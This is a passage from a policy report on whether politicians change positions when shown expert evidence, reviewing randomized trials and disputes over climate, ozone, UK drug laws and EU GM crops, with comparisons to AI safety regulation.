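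Officials who accept the same estimates can still disagree about who must prove what, and that dispute isn't factual. In the United States, a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Companies can sell most other products without such proof, and the government has to show a danger before it can ban them. If nobody knows whether a new AI model is dangerous, the rule for drugs would keep it off the market, while the rule for most other products would let people use it. More research might resolve the uncertainty, but it can't determine who should bear the consequences in the meantime. As with inductive risk, the answer depends on which mistake an official thinks is worse.

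Facts and values are not always this easy to separate. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five kinds of premise include no separate category for disputes about whether evidence is good enough to justify a belief or an action. They reclassified a few such cases by hand as disagreements about values. Participants in Rosenberg's project had a similar disagreement about how much to trust long theoretical arguments. Distrust of such arguments isn't exactly a value, since people could check how often similar reasoning has been right. But they would first have to agree on which past predictions were similar enough to count.

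## Do politicians change their minds when shown evidence?

The information view predicts that officials will change their positions once they have the evidence, while the values and interests views predict that many won't. A good way to test this is to give the evidence to randomly chosen officials and compare them with the rest, because the two groups start out alike on average. Comparing officials who are already informed with those who aren't can't test it, because worry may lead people to learn more, as it may have in Field's survey.

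Politicians in trials like this have often moved toward the evidence, but how far depended on the subject and on what the researchers measured. Most of the trials were not about AI.

### Evidence that changed a policy

Many Brazilians don't pay their local taxes on time, and sending them a reminder letter is a cheap way to get more of them to pay. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether mayors would use such letters if they knew the research on them. From 1,818 mayors who attended a training convention in late 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on trials of reminder letters, and 37.9% of those invited came.

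Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the uninvited group, 32% of the mayors and finance officials they reached said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, because the mayors who chose to attend may have been keener to raise revenue. They then scaled up the difference to allow for invited mayors who didn't attend. Before this adjustment, the rise across all invited mayors was only about 4 points. The estimate for those who attended is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points.

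Attendance also changed beliefs. The instructor had told mayors that the letters raise tax compliance by about 12%. When interviewers later asked officials to estimate the effect, those in the uninvited group missed that figure by an average of 7 percentage points, and attendance reduced the error by about 1.4 points. Finance officials whose mayors had attended also gave more accurate estimates, so the mayors had apparently passed the information on.

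Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. But attending the session did not affect whether municipalities offered taxpayers financial incentives to pay, which suggests that it did more than get mayors thinking about tax.

The researchers picked reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously politically sensitive. Mayors had also told the researchers beforehand that they wanted more tax revenue. The mayors could therefore use the evidence to get something they already wanted, without breaking with a party or a donor.

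In a separate experiment, the same team asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a program for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. On average, the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the result of one study. Those who saw a result typically moved their estimate about a third of the way toward it, though about a quarter didn't move at all. They gave no extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

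The Brazilian officials were less good at judging how much a study should count. One study, from Colombia, had about 11 times as many participants as another, from Jamaica. Under standard statistical assumptions, it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to an official's own first guess, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. In an earlier study, the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville also found that policymakers paid too little attention to how precise an estimate was. As Hjort and colleagues note, those policymakers also responded more to good news about a program than to bad news, and so became too optimistic about it. The Brazilian officials showed no such tendency. If legislators respond as Vivalt and Coville's policymakers did, they will be too easily convinced that an audit rule works, so researchers who want such rules should be especially careful not to oversell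 them.

### Evidence that suits one party

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) covers three subjects that, unlike reminder letters, divide American political parties. The sample was 690 local and state policymakers, including some legislative staff. A randomly chosen group read one sentence saying that experts at several universities had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified foods are safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing. The needle exchange finding is awkward for Republicans, and the rent control finding for Democrats.

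Everyone then estimated what share of the relevant experts agreed with the conclusion, and said whether they supported the policy. The results below come from Lee's online appendix, converted to a 100-point scale:

| Subject | Effect on estimate of expert agreement | Effect on policy preference | Gap between the parties without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 10 | 4 (could be chance) | 29 |
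| Ban on genetically modified food | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Rent control | 14 | 9 | 29 |

Officials moved toward the experts whether or not the finding suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and got nearly identical results. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but rerunning the analysis can't show whether a new group of officials would respond the same way. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more recent experiment with local officials across the United States, which also found that strong evidence can shift attitudes.

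However, the effects on preferences were small. A change of 8 points is about half a step on Lee's seven-step preference scale. On needle exchanges and rent control, the gap between the parties was three to seven times as large as the effect of the evidence. The larger effects on estimates of expert agreement don't necessarily show that officials were persuaded, because they could repeat the experts' conclusions they had just read without believing them.

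Officials' responses to the evidence differed more by party when Lee counted how many took the experts' side instead of measuring how far each one moved. By this count, the party difference was statistically significant only on rent control, where the evidence raised the share siding with the economists from 13% to 18% among Democrats and from 49% to 70% among Republicans. Lee accepts that this points to some motivated reasoning alongside a wish to be accurate.

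Danish politicians showed a much stronger bias. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The researchers first measured how much each councillor preferred public or private provision of services. They then showed councillors invented figures for two providers and asked which had performed better. In one version, 107 parents were satisfied with one school and 32 were not, while 47 were satisfied with a smaller school and 9 were not. Councillors had to work out that the smaller school had the higher satisfaction rate. The researchers randomly varied which school did better and whether the table labelled the schools public and private or just A and B.

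When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, whatever they thought of privatization. When the schools were labelled "public" and "private", their accuracy depended on their views. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84% to 98% of councillors answered correctly when the figures fully suited their views, compared with 38% to 61% when the figures most contradicted them. A comparison group of ordinary Danes showed similar bias.

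Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias, since a councillor might dismiss one unwelcome figure but not five. So in a further experiment, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures on rehabilitation after injuries, all favoring the same provider. The chances of a correct answer, calculated here from the published regression, were:

| Better provider | Rows of figures | Strongest supporters of private provision | Strongest supporters of public provision |
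|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 | 77% | 50% |
| Private | 5 | 92% | 42% |
| Public | 1 | 46% | 85% |
| Public | 5 | 36% | 93% |

More evidence seems to have increased the bias, because it helped only the councillors who liked what it showed. Scientific skill had a similar effect in Kahan's survey on climate change. But the result for councillors is fragile. Of the four comparisons of how extra rows of evidence changed the influence of attitudes, only one was statistically significant. It compared five rows with one when the private provider was better. The differences in the lower half of the table could be due to chance.

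Lee's officials and the Danish councillors had different tasks, which may explain much of the contrast. Lee stated a conclusion and said that experts had reached it. The councillors had to find the conclusion themselves in a table where the worse provider had the larger number of satisfied users. A councillor who favored that provider could stop at the larger number because it matched what he expected, while one who favored the other provider had a reason to check the percentages. If that is what happened, researchers who brief officials on AI should state what test results mean instead of handing over the raw scores.

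Councillors in the Danish experiments were also never asked whether they would change their minds about privatization. A politician who misreads an invented table can still respond to a real report, and one who reads the report correctly can keep his position because his reasons for it have nothing to do with performance.

### From beliefs to bills

A few researchers have gone beyond surveys and looked at what legislators do after they receive expert help.

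In a trial reported in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly chose some US congressional offices to get help from the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a program that connects offices with researchers on child and family policy. The trial covered 96 offices and followed an inconclusive pilot, according to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology. Staff in the offices that got help came to value research more as a way to understand issues, and those offices introduced bills that used more research language.

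Such language can appear in a bill for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) studied legislative staff and the scientists who spend a year working in congressional offices. It found that Congress uses science mostly to support positions it already holds, and less often to form new ones. Suppose an office has decided to introduce a bill on foster care and asks a researcher for a statistic for the first section. The bill counts as using more research, though nobody has changed their mind. Even so, the statistic might help the bill pass, or the researcher might persuade the office to drop a clause that wouldn't work.

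Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, measured cosponsorship of bills, which is closer to a decision. After he briefed state legislators on pending bills, they and the legislators who shared their offices became more likely to cosponsor them, according to the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). In the same podcast, Christian Fong says that when members joined a new committee partway through a term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects.

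Both findings suggest that many legislators who never attend a briefing learn from a colleague who did. An AI researcher with time to brief only one legislator might do best to choose someone whom others already consult. But the findings also suggest that legislators often follow a trusted colleague without examining the evidence themselves, and a colleague who opposes AI rules can be just as influential.

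### Who looks at the evidence

In most of these trials, the researchers chose what evidence officials saw, whereas officials and their staff normally choose what to read. Most of the Brazilian mayors whom Hjort's team invited to a 45-minute session did not attend, and those who did were more likely to be young and college-educated. Politicians who respond fairly to the evidence they see could still disagree widely if each party sees different research.

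American parties seem to use different research. In 2025, Alexander Furnas and colleagues published an analysis in *Science* of the papers that congressional committees and think tanks cited between 1995 and 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, both parties cited more research over time, but the research they cited overlapped very little. Democratic-controlled committees and left-leaning think tanks were also significantly more likely to cite research than their counterparts on the right.

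Unlike the trials, this study is observational, so it can't show why the parties differ. Republican committees may ignore research that doesn't suit them, work on subjects that academics study less, distrust universities, or know fewer professors. Think tanks often exist to argue for a position, so their reports will cite whatever supports it. The study does show that the parties' citations don't reflect the even-handed response Lee found in a survey. An official can update fairly on a finding she is shown and still never ask for research that might prove her wrong.

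The best evidence on AI also concerns attention. In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly varied whether an email contained expert information, a narrative or neither, and recorded whether offices clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Compared with emails containing neither, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%.

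These are relative increases, so the absolute differences could be small. If 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), 64 would have responded to the expert information and 67 to the narrative. Narratives did at least as well as expert information, so offices may have responded to a more interesting email rather than to evidence. The experiment is still useful to anyone who wants legislators to pay attention to AI, but clicks and webinar sign-ups don't show how legislators will vote. A staff member may click because she is curious or because her boss wants to oppose a bill.

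### How AI safety rules compare

The evidence had different effects in different trials. Three likely reasons are how much it would cost an official to act on it, whether the subject divides the parties, and whether the researchers measured beliefs, attention or action:

| Participants | Cost of acting | Party issue? | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors | Low | No | Use of reminder letters 15–24 months later | Up about 10 percentage points among those who attended |
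| US state and local officials | None, in a survey | Yes, to varying degrees | Stated policy preference | Up 4 to 9 points out of 100 |
| Danish councillors | None, in a survey | Yes | Correct reading of figures | Up to 51 percentage points worse when figures contradicted their views |
| Congressional offices | Low | Depends on the bill | Language of bills | More research language |
| State legislative offices (AI) | Almost none | Only slightly at the time | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | Up 28% with expert information |

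The trials also differed in country, subject and method, so we can't be sure how much each reason matters. None varied the cost of a policy while keeping everything else the same. No trial showed politicians abandoning an expensive or strongly partisan position because of a briefing, but few gave them a real chance to.

Incident reporting is the proposal before Congress most like a reminder letter. It would cost companies fairly little, and both parties have sponsored versions of it. Officials of both parties want to know if an AI system has helped someone attack a power grid. A legislator who has never considered such a rule might well support it after a good briefing.

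Hjort's mayors, however, saw several trials that measured how much money the letters brought in. Nobody has comparable evidence that incident reports reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, and researchers can't get it by waiting for catastrophes and counting them. A mayor can also order reminder letters on her own authority, while a legislator has to persuade a majority. If 60 members of a 100-seat chamber oppose a bill and a briefing changes the minds of one in ten of them, the bill still fails by 54 votes to 46.

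Shutdown powers and a ban on superintelligence are much less like reminder letters. A ban would forgo large benefits if the skeptics are right, and Republicans who supported either measure would risk looking disloyal to Trump. So a briefing on the danger may build little more support for these measures than Lee's sentence about needle exchanges built among Republicans.

An honest researcher also couldn't write a sentence like Lee's about the probability of catastrophe, because experts don't agree on it. A sentence about the disclosure rules that experts on both sides support would be narrower, but opponents would have a harder time finding an expert to dispute it.

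### A trial for AI

A trial with state legislators could settle much of this question. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to four groups. One group would get no briefing. The others would each get an hour-long briefing on the risks of frontier AI from a worried expert, a skeptical one, or both together. All three briefings would then describe the same pending bill, such as one on incident reporting, and what it would cost.

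Before and after the briefings, legislators would privately estimate the chance of a catastrophe, how much of that risk the bill would remove and what it would cost. They would also say in confidence whether they supported it. The researchers would then follow their cosponsorships and votes for two years, as Hjort's team followed the mayors. The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the trial should find |
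|---|---|
| Information | After the worried or joint briefing, private support and votes for the bill rise in both parties |
| Values | Legislators accept that the danger is greater, and agree on what the bill would do, but many still oppose it even in private |
| Interests | Private support rises but votes don't, except among members who are retiring |
| Divided experts | Opinions follow whichever expert gave the briefing, and the joint briefing leaves legislators divided |

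More than one of these explanations could be true. Republicans might respond as the values view predicts and Democrats as the information view predicts, so the trial would need enough members of each party to compare them. Repeating the trial with a stricter bill would show whether a briefing that wins votes for incident reports can also win votes for shutdown powers.

The researchers could add a survey experiment to find out which features of a bill matter most. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) used a suitable method, a conjoint experiment. In November 2025, 1,713 local policymakers recommended whether to expand various policies, based on evidence that varied in several ways at once. An experiment on AI bills could vary a bill's cost, its sponsor's party and the strength of the evidence for it, then estimate how much stronger the evidence must be to make up for a sponsor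 from the other party.

Getting enough legislators would be the hardest part. Suppose that 10% would cosponsor the bill without a briefing, and that attending one raises this to 15%. If everyone attended the briefing they were offered, the trial would need about 700 legislators per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 38% attended, as in Brazil, the difference between the groups would shrink to about 2 points, and each group would need more than 4,000 legislators. The United States has only about 7,400 state legislators in total. Zelizer also found that information spreads between office mates, so legislators without a briefing could learn from those who had one. The researchers could assign whole offices to the same group, but they would then need even more legislators.

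The researchers would therefore have to recruit volunteers before dividing them into groups, since volunteers are more likely to attend. But legislators who volunteer for an hour on AI risk are probably easier to persuade than those who don't.

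## What happened when experts and governments disagreed in other fields

The trials followed politicians for two years at most, but some disputes between scientists and governments have lasted decades, long enough for elections, new technology and changes of mind. Four well-documented ones concern climate change, the ozone layer, illegal drugs in Britain, and genetically modified crops in the EU. For each, it is useful to know whether experts agreed, whether officials knew the evidence, what officials objected to, and what changed the outcome.

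In the climate and ozone disputes, scientists warned of a danger and many governments were slow to act. In the other two disputes, scientific advisers told governments that a product was less dangerous than the law implied, and governments kept the strict rules anyway. So a government that rejects expert advice may be more cautious than the experts.

### Climate change

Between 97% and 99.9% of the peer-reviewed literature supports the view that human activity is changing the climate, according to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). American officials have known the main findings for decades. The NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee in 1988 that warming had begun, and in 1992 the Senate approved a UN treaty aimed at preventing dangerous climate change.

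In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any emissions treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries. Senators could vote for it without disputing the science. Their argument resembles the argument that AI rules would make the United States lose to China.

Companies that sold or depended on fossil fuels encouraged doubt about climate science. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, told the public in the 1990s that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. In 1995, its own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established.

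American voters also began to divide by party. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that many Republicans became skeptical about climate change in reaction against Democratic leaders, rather than by following their own. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls, going back to 1986, with a computer analysis of news coverage. Skepticism rose and fell with the cues from party leaders in the news, especially those from Democrats. To test whether the cues caused the skepticism, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which they say adds evidence that they did.

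Another study, summarized in NCEL's *Policy Update*, found that Americans' climate opinions shifted between 2008 and 2011 along with the environmental voting record of their member of Congress. Voters may have followed their representatives, or the reverse.

*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how climate change went from a "hard" issue, which seemed to require technical expertise, to an "easy" one, on which many people react out of habit and loyalty. It calls these reactions "immune to rational argument", which seems too strong. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change and varied its stated source. Attributing it to Republican or military leaders could make it more effective. If AI follows the same pattern, loud support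 for safety rules from Democratic leaders could reduce Republican votes for those rules, and a Republican sponsor could win some back.

British party leaders gave different cues on climate change than American ones did. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister who had trained as a chemist, warned the United Nations about it in 1989, and in 2008 only a handful of members of Parliament voted against a law that set binding emissions targets. In the United States, Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 with only Democratic votes, and a Republican Congress cut many of them in 2025. The elections in between explain that reversal much better than any change in the science does.

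### Does education help?

Kahan's survey found that the people who scored highest on science and numeracy disagreed most about climate change. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, checked whether this happens on other subjects too. They used the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, from 2006 and 2010. For six subjects, they tested whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge:

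| Subject | Wider with more general education? | Wider with science courses? | Wider with higher science test scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | No | No | No |

("Yes" means that the result was statistically significant at the 1% level.)

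Americans disagreed about genetically modified food, but not along political lines, and more education didn't divide them politically. Knowledge seems to widen a political gap only where one already exists. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest this may be because educated people are better at defending what they want to believe, gain confidence faster than knowledge, or are more likely to know which side their group has taken.

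The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations or show that education caused the wider gaps. The climate analysis is also weak because it covered only 141 people. But the contrast among the six subjects suggests that it matters when people receive information. An official who learns about AI risk before her party takes a position may judge it as Americans judged genetically modified food. Once the party has taken a position, the same information may mostly help her defend it.

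### Telling people that scientists agree

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, and telling them may be an inexpensive way to build support for action. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the "gateway belief model" in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). In this model, people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to believe that climate change is real and to worry about it, which makes them more likely to support action.

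Većkalov and colleagues, including van der Linden, tested such messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, while a control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. The table shows how much the climate message changed each answer. The last column gives the chance that a random person who read the climate message scored higher than a random person in the control group, which would be 50% if the message had no effect. These chances were calculated for this report and assume that answers follow a bell curve.

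| Answer after reading | Effect in standard deviations | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among climate scientists | 0.47 | 63.0% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 52.8% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 51.7% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (could be chance) | 50.6% |

Kahan is the best-known critic of the model. His theory of cultural cognition implies that people will resist a consensus that threatens their group. The trial is evidence against that prediction. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because their first guesses were further off.

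Critics can still object that people may learn what scientists think without changing what they want governments to do. Defenders of the model can reply that this is the result to expect if each step in the model has only a small effect on the next. The message moved belief in human causes about a fifth as much as it moved estimates of agreement (0.10 compared with 0.47). If a fifth of that change carried over to support for action, the effect would be 0.02, which is what the trial found. The model could therefore be right but of little use to anyone who wants to change policy with a single message.

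The trial is a limited guide to politicians because none of its participants had to vote in a legislature. Most were also unpaid volunteers recruited online, 68% had a degree, and the trial measured their support for action with one general question.

A third group also read that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, but this had no additional effect on worry or support. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that most people already had a fairly accurate idea of that figure, or that 88% was too low to persuade them. Opponents can also use messages about consensus to make scientists seem less united. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which material from skeptical organizations lowered people's estimates of how much climate scientists agree.

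### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Scientists took the idea seriously but disagreed about how great the danger was. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979, but at 2% to 4% in 1984.

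In 1985, British scientists reported that a large hole, which nobody had predicted, was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. When 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs, air currents or the sun had caused the hole. About two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments through it announced strong evidence implicating CFCs.

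Officials who signed the treaty therefore knew that the evidence was incomplete. Some members of the Reagan administration thought regulation would cost too much, but the president's economic advisers estimated that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controlling CFCs would cost. In the earlier formula, p was uncertain, but L was so much larger than C that the rule was worth having anyway.

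DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed regulation. It scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules began to look unlikely. In 1986 it came out in favor of international limits and said it could produce substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. The science was still unsettled, so DuPont's interests explain this change better than the evidence does. The United States might have regulated CFCs on its own, which would have put American producers at a disadvantage, and DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes.

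DuPont's next change of position looks more like a response to evidence. In early March 1988, its chairman told senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a large scientific review found that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. But a company without substitutes for CFCs might have questioned the review instead.

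The treaty's design helped governments agree while the science was unsettled. It required countries to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade, gave developing countries longer, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It also committed governments to review the limits at least every four years. A government that doubted the danger in 1987 could accept the first cuts without committing to any that might follow. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the date forward.

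Adopting the rule also affected its cost, because DuPont had little reason to develop expensive substitutes while CFCs were legal and cheap. An official who estimated the cost in 1985 from the substitutes then on sale would have put it too high.

### Why a minister dismissed his drugs adviser

British law sorts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. Ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before moving a drug between classes, but they can reject its advice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in Class C. Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, moved it up to Class B, partly because nobody knew what stronger varieties might do to young people's mental health.

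David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, became the council's chair later that year. In early 2009 he published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused a serious accident about once in every 350 outings, and that ecstasy caused a serious incident once in every 10,000 uses. Smith told him to apologize. The council then recommended moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, and Smith refused.

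In October 2009 a research center published a lecture in which Nutt ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith, dismissed him, saying that Nutt couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Johnson didn't base the decision on any error in the rankings. Nutt's supporters replied that he had only described the evidence, and several members of the council resigned.

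Ministers couldn't claim to lack information, since the council existed to supply it. Smith argued from inductive risk, saying that it was worse to be too lenient by mistake than too strict. She may also have feared headlines about a government soft on drugs, and we can't tell from the public record which reason mattered more.

The government accepted other advice from the council. In 2004 it moved cannabis down to Class C on the council's recommendation, and weeks after dismissing Nutt it followed the council's advice to ban several "legal highs". But the disputed drugs have stayed where they were, with cannabis in Class B and ecstasy in Class A.

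### How experts ranked 20 drugs

Nutt then formed an independent committee, and in 2010 he published a more elaborate ranking in *The Lancet* with Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips. They used multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for combining different kinds of harm or benefit into one number. At a one-day workshop, experts judged 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harms to users, such as death and dependence, and seven for harms to others, such as crime and damage to families.

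For each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and the experts scored the others in proportion. They then gave each criterion a weight, and added everything up:

overall harm = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 16 × score 16)

To set the weights, the experts considered how much the most and least harmful drugs differed on each criterion, and how much that difference mattered. The size of the difference is a factual question, but how much it matters is a value judgment. For example, a pharmacologist can estimate how many people die of heroin overdoses, but experiments can't determine how many burglaries are as bad as one death.

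Alcohol came first with 72 points, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. The paper gave separate subtotals for harm to users and harm to others, so it's easy to see what would happen if someone weighed the two differently:

| Weighting | Alcohol | Heroin | Crack cocaine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' own | 72 | 55 | 54 |
| Harm to others counts a third as much | 41 | 41 | 43 |
| Only harm to users counts | 26 | 34 | 37 |
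| Only harm to others counts | 46 | 21 | 17 |

Two people can use different rows of the table without either making a scientific mistake. Someone who thinks adults should be free to harm themselves would use the last row, where alcohol scores more than twice as high as heroin. A doctor who thinks only about her patients might use the third row, where alcohol scores lowest of the three.

Nutt and his coauthors said that only large changes to the weights would change the rankings much, and the table partly supports them. Alcohol stays first unless harm to others counts less than about 40% as much as it did for the experts. But the ranking also depends on the method. In 2007 Nutt and other colleagues had ranked 20 drugs by averaging nine ratings with equal weights, which is also a value judgment, and alcohol came fifth.

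A ranking of harm also doesn't show what the law should be. Alcohol scores high partly because so many people drink it, and they drink it partly because it's legal. A minister considering a ban needs to know how much harm it would prevent and what enforcing it would cost (r and C in the audit example). Experts ranking the risks of AI face the same two problems.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

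Companies need permission to sell or grow a genetically modified crop in the EU. The European Food Safety Authority first assesses whether the crop is safe. National governments then vote, and if they can't reach a large enough majority for or against, the decision passes to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

The European Food Safety Authority has repeatedly concluded that the genetically modified crops it assessed were as safe as conventional ones, but many governments have voted against them. In 2014, 19 of the 28 EU member states opposed an insect-resistant maize that had received favorable opinions, and only five supported it. The 19 lacked the weighted votes to block it. European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, a different maize that the EU approved in 1998.

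Critics of these crops feared allergic reactions and other health effects, according to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026). They also feared that seed companies would gain control over farmers and that modified genes would spread to other crops. The safety authority can assess allergies but cannot determine how much power a seed company should have, so a minister could accept its opinion and still vote against approval.

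For years, EU law gave governments a reason to disguise such objections. A country that wanted to ban an approved crop had to claim that the crop threatened health or the environment. In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation for other reasons, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Within months, 17 countries and parts of two others did so. They could then argue openly about their values, as Sarewitz recommends. But the change covered only growing the crops, and governments remained deadlocked over importing them for food and animal feed.

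The EU's 2015 opt-out let each country set stricter rules on growing genetically modified crops than the EU did, which is the reverse of preemption. Congress might find it easier to pass a federal AI law if states could likewise keep stricter rules. AI companies would object that they can't easily build a different model for each state, whereas a farmer in Spain can plant a crop that France bans.

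EU law has since changed for some gene-edited crops. Gene editing lets breeders alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that plants made this way fell under the existing rules, and the European Commission proposed lighter ones in July 2023. The European Parliament passed the lighter rules on June 17, 2026, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). They entered into force in July 2026 but won't apply until July 17, 2028.

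The new law divides edited plants into two categories. The first, NGT-1, covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, they will treat it much like any other plant. All other edited plants are NGT-2 and stay under the old rules, including safety assessment and labeling. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, countries can still ban the cultivation of NGT-2 plants, and organic farmers can't use either category.

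Detlef Weigel, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute, told Último Segundo that there is no convincing scientific reason to treat a plant like a classic transgenic crop if it has no foreign DNA and only changes that could arise naturally. The law mostly follows this reasoning, but at Parliament's request it excludes herbicide-tolerant plants from NGT-1, however small the edit. Breeders can also produce herbicide tolerance by conventional methods, so the exclusion reflects a view about how Europe should farm.

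Opponents also talked more about corporate power than safety. A campaigner at Friends of the Earth accused the EU of putting the profits of a few biotechnology giants ahead of farmers' rights, and Parliament rejected the limits on seed patents that organic farming groups wanted. Supporters, including groups representing farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers, said the law would help Europe innovate and adapt to climate change. Legislators could accept this argument without reversing their position on older genetically modified crops, which remain under the old rules.

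### What the cases have in common

| Dispute | Did experts agree? | Did officials have the evidence? | Main objections | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (US) | Yes, about the cause | Yes | Cost; rivals doing less | Elections |
| Ozone | About the mechanism, but not the size of the danger | Yes, though it was incomplete | Cost | Substitutes, DuPont's support and a treaty that governments could tighten |
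| British drug laws | Mostly, on the council | Yes | Caution; the message to the public | Nothing, for cannabis and ecstasy |
| EU crops | Mostly, about food safety | Yes | Corporate power; the environment; farm policy | A new technique, for some crops |

In all four disputes, the officials in charge had received the main findings, in two cases from their own advisory body. That counts against the view that policymakers disagree with experts because they lack information, although many legislators probably never read the evidence. Officials may also know less about subjects that get less attention, as AI did until recently.

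Expert agreement mattered less than one might expect. Governments acted on ozone depletion while scientists still disagreed about how bad the damage would be, and the United States did much less about climate change even though scientists agreed far more about it. Divisions among experts can't easily explain this contrast. The cost of acting explains more of it, because CFCs were a much smaller part of the economy than fossil fuels.

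Even so, new evidence seems to have changed DuPont's position in 1988, and it helped persuade governments to tighten the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, the people it reached could act on it cheaply.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI, like CFCs, comes from a small number of companies, so a treaty or a national law could cover most of the industry. One large company changing sides could also change the politics.

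But no substitute for frontier AI is in sight. DuPont could stop making CFCs and still sell refrigerants, while a company that gave up its most capable models would lose its product. The comparison works better for rules that require audits or incident reports, because companies could follow them and keep selling their models. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to make powerful models safe, that might help AI regulation as much as DuPont's chemists helped the ozone treaty.

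AI researchers also agree much less about the danger of AI than climate scientists do about the danger of climate change. The Montreal Protocol suggests that governments can still start with a modest rule if they commit to reviewing it.

Policymakers might have to review an AI law more often than every four years. The EU needed eight years to get from the court ruling on gene editing to a new law, and will need two more to apply it. If an AI law had taken ten years and come into effect in 2026, officials would have started work on it in 2016, before anyone had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

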